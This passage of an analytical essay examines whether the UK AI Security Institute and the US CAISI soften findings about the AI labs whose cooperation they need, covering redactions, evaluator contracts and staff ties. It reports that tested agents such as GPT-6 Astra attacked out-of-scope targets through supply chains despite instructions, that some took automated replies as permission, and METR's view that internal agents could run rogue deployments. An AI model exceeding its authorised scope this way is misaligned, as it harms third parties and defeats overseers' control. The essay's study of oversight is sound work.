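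AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, and the institute published on 4 August, naming both companies. Axios also named them that day in its headline, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

This is weaker evidence of independence than it appears, because the accident was AISI's own. Its agents had bothered strangers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and AISI had to contact GitHub and the people affected. It also reported the incident to the National Cyber Security Centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, according to Eastern Eye. With so many people informed, AISI could hardly have kept the incident quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed similar incidents in the preceding weeks, so the labs had already made this kind of accident public.

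A suspicious reader could also find soft wording in the report. AISI asked for "caution and nuance", accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and stressed, as OpenAI did in its response, that customers never receive the models in the tested configurations. But AISI's admissions were accurate. It had left the internet open without live monitoring, and in some runs a badly configured prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible without going out of bounds. AISI also reported that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, which is the strongest evidence against blaming the test setup.

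AISI published a new post on the case on 23 October, 12 days after the news that the White House had restored its access to new models. "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" examined why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. An institute whose main concern was to avoid offending Anthropic would have dropped the subject. Eastern Eye reports that AISI had also suspended its own testing of Mythos after the incident, so it gave up, for safety, some of the access that critics think it guards most carefully.

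The September finding is a better test, because no accident forced AISI to publish. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI used a fully simulated environment to study whether the model would repeat the summer's misconduct. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra attacked out-of-scope targets through the software they relied on, a method known as a supply-chain attack, and succeeded in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still did this occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated.

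In the opening summary of *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI reported that the lab's new flagship behaved worse than the two models before it, a finding that was probably unwelcome to the lab. AISI published the report on 28 September, four days after Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI. The main caveat was that Astra might have noticed signs of the simulation and acted differently as a result. AISI added that the model could possibly attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

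A tester may have less to lose by criticising a lab when its access is already in doubt, so the timing may be less brave than it looks. If the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that it will lose access whatever it writes, publishing can only put the remaining 50% chance of keeping access at risk. With V at 100, the amount at stake falls to 50 and the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.2. In this case the danger also came from the White House, which had shown no sign of objecting to AISI's criticism of OpenAI.

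On 4 September, the day after Astra's launch, the analyst firm Futurum Group reported part of the finding in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. It said AISI had found that the model sometimes went out of bounds, for example by attacking a simulated software supply chain, although the task had stated what was in scope. AISI's own post came 24 days later and compared the rate with those of earlier models. That was longer than the six days AISI needed for its findings on Mythos in April. AISI may have spent the time reading transcripts or in discussions with OpenAI, but the dates don't show which.

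OpenAI kept cooperating after the post. According to OpenAI's account in TRT Haber, AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November. So OpenAI has twice given AISI a new model within a few months of unflattering publicity. This should lower AISI's estimate of p, but not by much. If the true chance of losing access were 10% each time, AISI would keep its access after two critical reports 81% of the time.

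### Danger as a selling point

AISI's next large finding, published on 1 December in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was about capability. AISI tested the models on a simulated company network that it had hardened and given no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models took control of the network in every run they completed and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, said the institute had expected the test to last much longer.

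Much of the technical report consists of caveats. Some make the result less frightening: the models' safeguards were off, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. But AISI also warned that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human helper could make the models more effective. A tester trying to please OpenAI would not have needed to include that warning, so the caution looks like ordinary scientific practice. The National Cyber Security Centre did not treat the result as reassuring. Peter Haigh, its deputy technology chief, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

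A finding of this kind may not hurt a lab. A company that sells AI to businesses and governments may be happy for a public institute to announce that its model solved the hardest test available. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators had wondered whether even the August incidents were a stunt to show off the power of the new models. There is no evidence of a stunt, but the suspicion points to a weakness in using alarming findings to measure a tester's independence. A lab has little reason to punish a tester for publicity that it partly welcomes, so p is low and the tester publishes.

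Three other kinds of finding would harm a lab more: that its safeguards fail when switched on, as they are for customers; that a claim in its launch documents is false; or that it released a model after AISI had privately warned of a serious problem. The August, September and December reports contain none of these, since AISI ran all three sets of tests with the labs' cyber safeguards off. The September report comes closest to damaging criticism because it covers Astra's conduct as well as its skill, but AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour.

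AISI does study safeguards that are switched on, but it tends to describe the results without naming the company. AISI's list of publications up to late October 2026 includes a February post on an automated technique that defeats "the best defended systems" and a July post on early lessons from attacking the monitors that labs use internally. Neither post's summary names a lab, whereas the summaries of the capability tests name Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Leaving out the names spares the labs embarrassment, but it also avoids telling attackers whose defences fail against which technique, so a tester with a legal right of access might well do the same.

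### Unpublished tests and gentle wording

Security concerns are a weaker explanation for the gaps in AISI's list of publications. In November and December 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-release evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. After that, no title or summary on the list names a lab's model that AISI had tested until 26 November 2025, when a post on alignment covered three versions of Claude. The labs released many models in those 11 months, and AISI had tested at least one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before its launch in September.

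No title names a model from Google, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI either. Yet Eastern Eye lists Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers whose latest systems AISI tests. AISI announced a wider research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and by October 2026 it was testing Gemini 4 Argon. Either AISI has found little worth reporting about these companies' models, or it has reported its findings somewhere less visible.

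The second possibility is quite likely for some of the tests. Titles don't reliably show what results a paper contains, and AISI often tests several companies' models together, as in its comparison of seven language models in simulated cyber-attacks. A lab may also summarize AISI's findings in its own launch documents. Some tests will have found nothing remarkable, and a small staff has more useful work to do than writing these up. All of this is equally consistent with an institute that publishes freely and one that withholds awkward findings about Google.

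Evaluators outside government also leave results unpublished. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score. The pilot was meant to prove that an auditor could hide its questions from a lab while the lab hid its model from the auditor. The missing score therefore does not necessarily mean that Gemini did badly, but the public cannot check.

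When AISI does publish, its choice of emphasis can favour the labs. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, released in December 2025, drew on two years of testing. AISI had got past the safeguards of every system it tested, but its experts now needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safety rules across the board), up from minutes. Computer Weekly covered the report under the headline *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, though it would have been equally accurate to say that every safeguard had failed.

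Neither emphasis would have been dishonest, so this case turns on who preferred the cheerful one.

 

Ministers had their own reasons to welcome good news, because the government was promoting AI as a source of growth and better public services. AISI also avoided presenting the report as policy advice. If an optimistic tone came from the department, it would still be a problem for readers, but a legal right to test models would not change it.

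### CAISI on Chinese and American models

The contrast is sharper in the American centre's publications. In September 2025 CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and CAISI's parent agency, NIST, announced the results under the centre's name. NIST said the models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that their security shortcomings and censorship might put developers, consumers and national security at risk. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates".

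CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese developer, was highly censored in Chinese. NIST reported that a month after release, the model had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. NIST reported that the model beat GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks, but trailed the leading closed American models.

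CAISI has found serious faults in American products too. In July 2025 its experts discovered two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. The public learned this from OpenAI's own *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which presents the findings as an example of how voluntary collaboration improves security. Within a month of that publication, by contrast, a cabinet secretary announced flaws in Chinese models as a victory over a rival.

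This is roughly how a centre would behave if it softened its criticism of the labs it depended on, but there are several other explanations. The simplest is that CAISI did as it was told. The Trump administration ordered the comparison, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags*, and the president's AI Action Plan had called for it. CAISI's report calls Chinese models "adversary AI", a phrase that South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) highlighted and that reads like the language of trade policy.

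The Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. CAISI needs no permission to test such a model and makes no promises to its developer. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so a public warning is the main protection for users. OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent for all its customers at once, so it made sense to tell the company first and the public later.

National loyalty may explain the rest. An agency of the Commerce Department might go easier on American companies even if it had a legal right to test every model they made. That bias would not come from dependence on the labs' consent, so compulsory access would not remove it.

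AISI's record suggests that orders and loyalty matter more here than dependence. AISI relies on the same labs' consent, yet it has published findings of misconduct by Claude and GPT models under its own name. In July 2026 it also found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI reported a larger gap of eight months, but it was measuring overall capability, so the difference does not show that CAISI exaggerated.

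A cleaner test would use American open-weight models. CAISI could download one from a developer that has nothing else it wants to examine, and so nothing to withhold. If CAISI criticised that model as freely as it criticised DeepSeek's but stayed quiet about OpenAI's and Anthropic's, dependence would be the more likely reason for its silence. If it stayed quiet about all the American models, the more likely reason would be their nationality.

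### Comparisons that could detect softening

Published criticism cannot show whether AISI softens its findings, because outsiders don't know how many findings there were. Suppose one institute makes four serious findings and publishes them all, while another makes twelve, publishes the four that would probably have leaked, and withholds the other eight. The public would see four critical reports from each. AISI's work in 2026 shows that a voluntary tester can embarrass the labs that give it access, but an institute that softened only its less dramatic findings could have produced the same record.

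The most informative comparison would be between the private and public accounts of the same test. METR offers a template in its study of the most capable internal systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published between March and June 2026.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without humans knowing. METR also wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

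METR depends on the labs at least as heavily as AISI does, yet it still published an uncomfortable conclusion. This may have been easier because the conclusion covered AI companies collectively, so no lab had much reason to feel singled out. The private reports would show whether METR criticized any one lab more harshly.

Someone with clearance to read both versions, such as an auditor or a member of a parliamentary committee, could do the same for AISI. They would list each finding that the public version omits or states more mildly, and ask AISI why. Removing a dangerous detail or correcting a mistake would count as restraint. If many of the remaining changes followed a lab's complaint, that would be strong evidence of softening. Drafts from before and after the lab's comments would make the comparison more precise. It is unclear whether AISI's agreements with the labs would allow this,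 because their terms on publication are mostly confidential.

A public register would be easier to arrange. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance so that others can notice when results go unpublished. AISI could likewise register each test of a lab's model when it begins, with a date for publishing either the result or a reason for withholding it. Outsiders could then see whether the missing results cluster around particular companies, although they would not know what those results were.

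One could also compare AISI with the EU's AI Office, which has legally guaranteed access. If both ran similar tests on the same models and AISI's accounts were regularly milder, dependence would be a plausible cause. Comparing AISI's own reports from before and after the access scare of September 2026 would not require two testers to run similar tests, but AISI has published only about ten reports on named models since 2024, too few to reveal a modest change in tone.

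AISI has said it intends to have METR review the July incident independently. METR could check whether the published account matches the transcripts, but it would be judging criticism of labs whose goodwill it also needs.

None of these comparisons would reveal a test that AISI never ran. If staff expect a lab to resist having its internal monitoring examined, they may leave that test out of the plan, and there will be no draft to compare and no entry in the register. An investigator would have to ask the staff which tests they had considered and why they dropped them.

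## Confidential findings and control over publication

AISI's staff may also leave out a finding because they have promised to keep it confidential. Unlike testers who choose to soften a report, testers bound by a confidentiality clause may have to withhold a finding even if they are willing to offend the lab. Some of these promises protect the public and others mainly protect the company, but a reader who sees only a redacted paragraph can't tell which kind applies.

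### Attack details, trade secrets and embarrassing results

The best case for keeping findings confidential is when they would help an attacker. According to Marta Granados Hernández, a Google policy fellow writing for the think tank CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before launch. The public could learn this without learning how AISI found the flaws. Secrecy about a flaw usually matters less once the lab has fixed it, although the same attack may still work on another company's model.

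AISI has similar reasons to protect some of its own methods. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) explains that AISI keeps the details confidential because someone could otherwise manipulate the results. A lab that knew the questions in advance could train its model to give harmless answers to them. Tests that bear on national security also draw on "very sensitive knowledge". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave this in AISI's founding paper as the reason only governments can run them.

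Trade secrets are a separate issue. They include how a lab trains its models, how much computing power it uses, and what its unreleased models can do. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks that arise when private evaluators get access to a model, including theft of the model, accidental exposure and stolen credentials. None of the seven is damage to a lab's reputation, even though Google supported the work and it might therefore be expected to reflect the labs' concerns.

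Labs have the weakest case for keeping a finding secret when it is merely embarrassing. Suppose a tester reports that a safeguard failed in six out of ten attempts, without describing the method. An attacker could do little with that figure, and a rival could copy nothing from it. The lab would mainly want to hide it because customers and ministers might think less of the company. The lab should have a chance to correct mistakes in such a finding, but not to suppress it.

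The same passage can contain both a trade secret and something embarrassing to the lab. METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the clearest example. METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated progress on well-specified tasks to be roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but stressed that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

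METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the redactions took out the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning limits on data, computing power or new methods that might slow the company down. A rival could use that analysis to work out where Anthropic expected its next gains, but the public could also use it to judge whether AI development was about to speed up further, the main risk METR had set out to assess.

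The subject was also awkward for Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Investors may have liked the news of faster progress, but it was hard to reconcile with Amodei's appeal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. If he is right, publishing some trade secrets would be dangerous, and even a tester acting purely in the public interest would withhold them.

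Anthropic could have redacted anything in METR's report but left the main conclusion in place, which counts against a simple cover-up. However, METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so removing the conclusion would have attracted attention. METR's Ajeya Cotra also wrote publicly that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Readers cannot check whether the missing evidence makes the company look better or worse. Infobae reports that METR acknowledged the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

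### What AISI may publish

AISI has never promised to publish everything. Its 2024 policy was to release "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. "Sensitive" can cover instructions for making a weapon, but an official who wanted to avoid a quarrel could also use it to withhold an awkward test score.

In November 2024, Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, repeated in *Our First Year* that AISI could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material. By then AISI had evaluated 16 models, although it reported on only two by name that year. It has since criticised several models by name, but its formal policy still allows it to be selective about what it publishes.

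Unpublished findings reach some readers. According to a UK government factsheet on AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, findings feed into daily dealings with AI companies, national security partners and counterparts abroad. This helps with repairing models and warning intelligence agencies. But these readers all either work for governments or own the models, and none is responsible for telling the public when AISI has left something out.

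The agreements that the AI Security Institute (AISI) has announced with labs, such as its research memorandum with Google DeepMind, reveal little about publication. CEPA also mentions agreements under which OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic share models before release. If a result were unwelcome, the important terms would be whether the lab sees a draft, how long it has to comment, who decides what is confidential, and whether AISI may reveal that the two sides disagreed. Outsiders don't know how AISI and the labs have settled these points, or whether every lab has the same deal.

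A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint in September 2026 reported that strict non-disclosure agreements also bind AISI's staff, who talk about their worries over new AI systems "behind closed doors". According to the column, many of them want more government intervention in the technology. The column does not give the wording of the agreements. Any employer that handles dangerous information and companies' secrets would need similar agreements, so their existence is not a sign of capture. But they make the public less likely to hear about a suppressed finding from the people who made it. British employment law voids any clause that would stop a worker from making a protected whistleblowing disclosure, but a junior researcher might hesitate to rely on this when a lab's secrets are involved.

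An outsider could request the findings under the Freedom of Information Act, which applies to AISI because it is part of a government department. The act has exemptions for national security, trade secrets and disclosures that would harm a company's commercial interests, but officials must weigh each of these against the public interest in disclosure. A separate exemption for information supplied in confidence by someone else has no such balancing test in the act itself. It would fit a lab's internal documents well. It should fit AISI's own test results less well, since AISI produced them, but a department could still argue that publishing a bad result would harm the lab's business, and could withhold embarrassing results on that ground. A requester who loses can complain to the Information Commissioner, but this may take months, and the lab may have replaced the model by then.

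Parliament has broader formal powers. A select committee of the House of Commons may send for people, papers and records. But civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers, who can instruct them to withhold information, and a committee has to know that a test took place before it can ask for the result. The chair of the Business and Trade Committee complained in September that the committee had struggled even to get a meeting with AISI.

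Legislation could have given AISI an explicit right to publish and defined what a lab may keep secret. Ilott and Leung welcomed the government's plan to put AISI on a statutory footing, which they expected to give it the "power and independence" it needed, but two years later AISI still has no such statute.

### Classified tests in the United States

The American arrangements are more secretive. According to CEPA, the US government has run a classified benchmarking process for AI models alongside CAISI's evaluations since June 2026. Benchmarking normally means giving different models the same tasks and comparing their scores. CEPA does not say which agency runs the process, which models it covers, or whether the labs see their scores. It is also unclear how the process relates to the White House's voluntary testing framework, which was still unpublished in September.

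Classification differs from a confidentiality agreement because the government decides what to hide. A lab cannot use it to keep a bad result from officials, who may learn a great deal. But the public learns nothing, and America's freedom-of-information law exempts properly classified material. Officials could also classify a result because it embarrassed the administration or a company the administration wanted to promote. Nobody outside the government could tell whether a result was classified for these reasons or because the test involved real weapons knowledge.

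US government secrecy also affects AISI. Granados Hernández writes that governments around the world do not want to depend on classified American assessments or on the companies' own claims. If the US government tests a model first and shares only a brief assurance with its allies, British ministers will have to trust that assurance unless AISI can test the model itself.

### What the labs asked of embedded evaluators

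The best public evidence of what labs want from testers comes from their negotiations in autumn 2026 with private embedded evaluators, which work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Those involved so far are non-profits such as METR and commercial firms such as Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Labs may ask for less from a government institute because it can offer them security expertise and goodwill with ministers, or for more because a government can regulate them. The negotiations are therefore not a guide to AISI's terms.

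Amodei wrote in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". In October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

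The labs said they worried that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. To prevent this, the negotiators discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. These measures would be enough if leaks were the only concern. Control over the wording of a published report also lets a company tone down criticism that reveals nothing to a rival.

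Contracts can give a lab much control over publication without mentioning editing. Reuters saw one that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely require this of the firms they work with. The restriction's effect on an evaluator depends on what counts as confidential. The evaluator can still publish a damning report if the term covers only the model's design and training data, but the lab can veto the whole report if it covers everything the evaluator learned on the lab's premises.

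Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. This is a weaker denial than it seems, because a right of approval is significant control. OpenAI replied that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

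OpenAI had set stricter terms that summer for a pilot review of its internal monitoring. Soni and Mehraj write in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while METR and the non-profit Redwood Research agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose redactions.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced its terms for METR, which are the top level of a three-tier system. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees would have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but kept the right to require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what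 they hide.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named in October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can challenge redactions publicly | None |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

METR got far better terms than the labs had reportedly been seeking ten days earlier. It had advantages a newer evaluator would lack, including years of work with the labs and a strong reputation. Amodei had also publicly promised editorial freedom a month before, and the Reuters story about the talks appeared that same week.

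Evaluators on the first tier are in a weaker position. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. SecureBio therefore has to earn the right to publish freely from the company it is judging, and a harsh first review might hurt its chances. Still, a company may reasonably want to see how a newcomer handles secrets before trusting it with more.

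Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the way regulators place permanent inspectors in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR's position is weaker, because bank inspectors work for an authority with legal powers. A bank cannot remove inspectors if it dislikes their findings, whereas Anthropic can presumably end its agreement with METR.

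Evaluators may hold back even when their written terms are good. METR and Redwood investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the two groups changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. The groups told Reuters that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing, and they stood by their findings.

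METR and Redwood also acknowledged that their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting the report were shaped by a fear that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This is stronger evidence than Lawrence Chan's general remark about staying on a lab's good side, because it concerns a particular report. It shows that fear of losing access can affect a published text even when the writers believe they are independent and say so. It doesn't show that METR and Redwood watered down anything important, and they were thinking of all developers as well as of their own access.

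Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told the Mint columnist that AISI "would be a good candidate" for an evaluator's role. If AISI took on such work, it would have to negotiate the same clauses. As a public body, it could publish the resulting agreement, which would give outsiders their first clear view of its terms.

### Terms that would protect a finding

The simplest remedy is to agree on publication rights before testing starts. OpenAI has proposed that labs and assessors settle scope and access in advance and that assessors control their findings. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have asked in a public letter for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Before testing, neither side knows what the results will be, and a lab that expects to do well has little reason to insist on a veto. After a bad result, it has a strong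 reason to claim that a passage is confidential.

Such an agreement with AISI could give the lab ten working days to point out errors and mark confidential passages. It would list the permitted reasons for redaction, which would not include damage to reputation. AISI would make the final decision on everything else. These terms would protect the report on the current model, but they could not stop an annoyed lab from withholding its next model. AISI would therefore still have an incentive to soften its wording.

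A lab would lose very little by disclosing that redactions exist, and METR has developed this practice furthest. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed METR its risk report with and without redactions, and METR judged the redactions justified on balance. In its review of the Claude Opus 4.6 risk report (2026), METR assessed redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states in one sentence that, except where noted, the participating companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

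Without that sentence, a reader would have to worry that even a few redactions might hide the evidence for the main conclusion. An evaluator can write such a sentence only if it has seen the full text and its job includes judging the redactions. When METR reviewed another Anthropic risk report in May, some of the evidence was not public, and METR (2026) did not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate.

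Redaction notices, however, show that text was deleted but not that wording was softened. They would not have shown the changes in emphasis and tone that METR and Redwood made after OpenAI's comments, which readers know about only because the two groups chose to disclose them. AISI could add a short note to each report on what it had changed at the lab's request.

A report should also list what the testers could not examine. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every evaluation record what the review excluded and how this limits the conclusion. Such a list rarely reveals a secret. If a report states that testers could not interview the training team, a rival learns almost nothing, but a minister learns that a clean result is weak evidence about training. METR did some of this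 in November, when it disclosed that Anthropic had held back relevant information in a small number of cases and had kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews. But Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen, so readers got only summaries of what METR saw and what was withheld.

The most ambitious remedy is tiered reporting, in which an independent overseer receives the full report and the public receives a summary. Mowshowitz backs a version of this, suggesting that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. The overseer could state whether the summary was fair without revealing any secrets. Suppose a lab labelled 40 redactions as trade secrets, and the overseer found that 12 contained nothing a competitor could use. Publishing those two numbers would embarrass the lab without helping its rivals, and would probably make it more careful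 next time.

Labs would reasonably object that every extra reader is a possible leak. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality, which range from public to restricted within the organisation. METR still had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. An overseer could reduce the risk by reading the full report at the lab or AISI and keeping no copy.

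Britain would also have to choose an overseer. The science department is a poor choice, because it runs AISI and its ministers want good relations with the labs. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee is used to handling secrets, but its main job is to oversee the intelligence agencies, and it would need technical staff to judge whether a training method was really a trade secret. Staff from AISI would be checking their own colleagues' work, and staff from the labs might be judging a former employer's claims.

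## Staff hired from the labs being tested

Several people who have led AISI's research used to work for the companies it tests. Jade Leung ran the governance team at OpenAI before becoming AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. She became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, worked at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind. Chris Summerfield, the research director, is an Oxford neuroscientist who has also worked at DeepMind. The institute's recent directors came from government. Adam Beaumont, interim director in mid-2026, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete had advised Downing Street.

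It is unclear how many of the other staff have worked at the labs being tested. The AI Security Institute says only that its technical staff have experience at industry, academic and non-profit labs. The Bloomberg column in Mint lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among their former employers, alongside safety organisations and universities. Neither gives a breakdown, so former employees of the tested labs could be a tenth of the technical staff or more than half.

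The American institute has had similar ties. Paul Christiano, its first head of AI safety, had led a team at OpenAI before founding a research non-profit. The director whom the White House pushed out in April 2026 had come from Anthropic. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic, which had signed a testing agreement with the institute while she was in charge. No evidence has emerged that she favoured the company in office. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. It is harder to tell how many of AISI's researchers have moved to labs, because junior scientists' job changes rarely make the news.

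Labs pay much better than either institute. AISI's advertisements for research staff in 2025 offered roughly £65,000 to £145,000, while Anthropic's for research posts in London often started above £200,000, not counting shares. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical talent despite the lower salaries, and the Mint column reports that many recruits took a pay cut. Someone who accepts such a cut probably cares about the work, but they could also regain the higher salary by returning to a lab.

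### The hope of a future job

An evaluator who plans to apply for a job at a lab next year may be reluctant to write a damning report about it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a case from private evaluation. While METR was assessing Anthropic in autumn 2026, one of its evaluators was in talks with the company about a job. METR disclosed the talks. But under AEF-1, the evaluators' own independence standard, evaluators state only whether staff "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor, so METR could truthfully answer no.

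Economists have measured how such hopes affect officials elsewhere. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) studied examiners at the US patent office, many of whom leave to work for law firms that file patents for clients. Examiners granted between a tenth and a fifth more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. The leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring, and it led the office to issue lower-quality patents, judging by how often later patents cited them.

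Much of the examiners' leniency extended to firms that might have hired them but didn't. That looks more like an effort to stay employable than the innocent explanation, that examiners end up at firms whose work they already understand and admire.

Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) found nearly the opposite in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, across 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the share of the harm the SEC recovered in penalties, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. On average, lawyers who later left for private law firms had been tougher. In Washington, however, there were some signs of leniency.

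Both findings can be right because the future employers wanted different things. A firm that files patents gains whenever an examiner approves one of its applications, and an examiner makes hundreds of these decisions, each with little outside attention. Law firms that defend companies against the SEC want lawyers who know how the SEC wins, and an SEC lawyer can best prove that by winning cases in public. The job offers also came from these firms, not from the companies the SEC was pursuing.

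The evidence for leniency is somewhat stronger. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how the same examiner treated different firms, so a few generous examiners could not have produced the result. DeHaan and colleagues mostly had to compare lawyers with one another, so some of the toughness they found may only mean that better lawyers win more cases and get more job offers.

AISI's work partly resembles both settings. Breaking a lab's safeguards is like winning a trial, because it demonstrates a skill that labs pay for, and the lab may well want to hire whoever did it. Deciding whether to call a weakness "serious" or "moderate", or whether to run an awkward test, is more like examining patents. Few people see the decision, and the company that benefits may later employ the researcher. A researcher who wants a lab job could therefore work harder to find flaws but understate how serious they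 are.

Both studies follow people leaving government. They do not show how officials treat a former employer, and AISI's leading scientists have usually come from the companies it tests.

### Shares in a former employer

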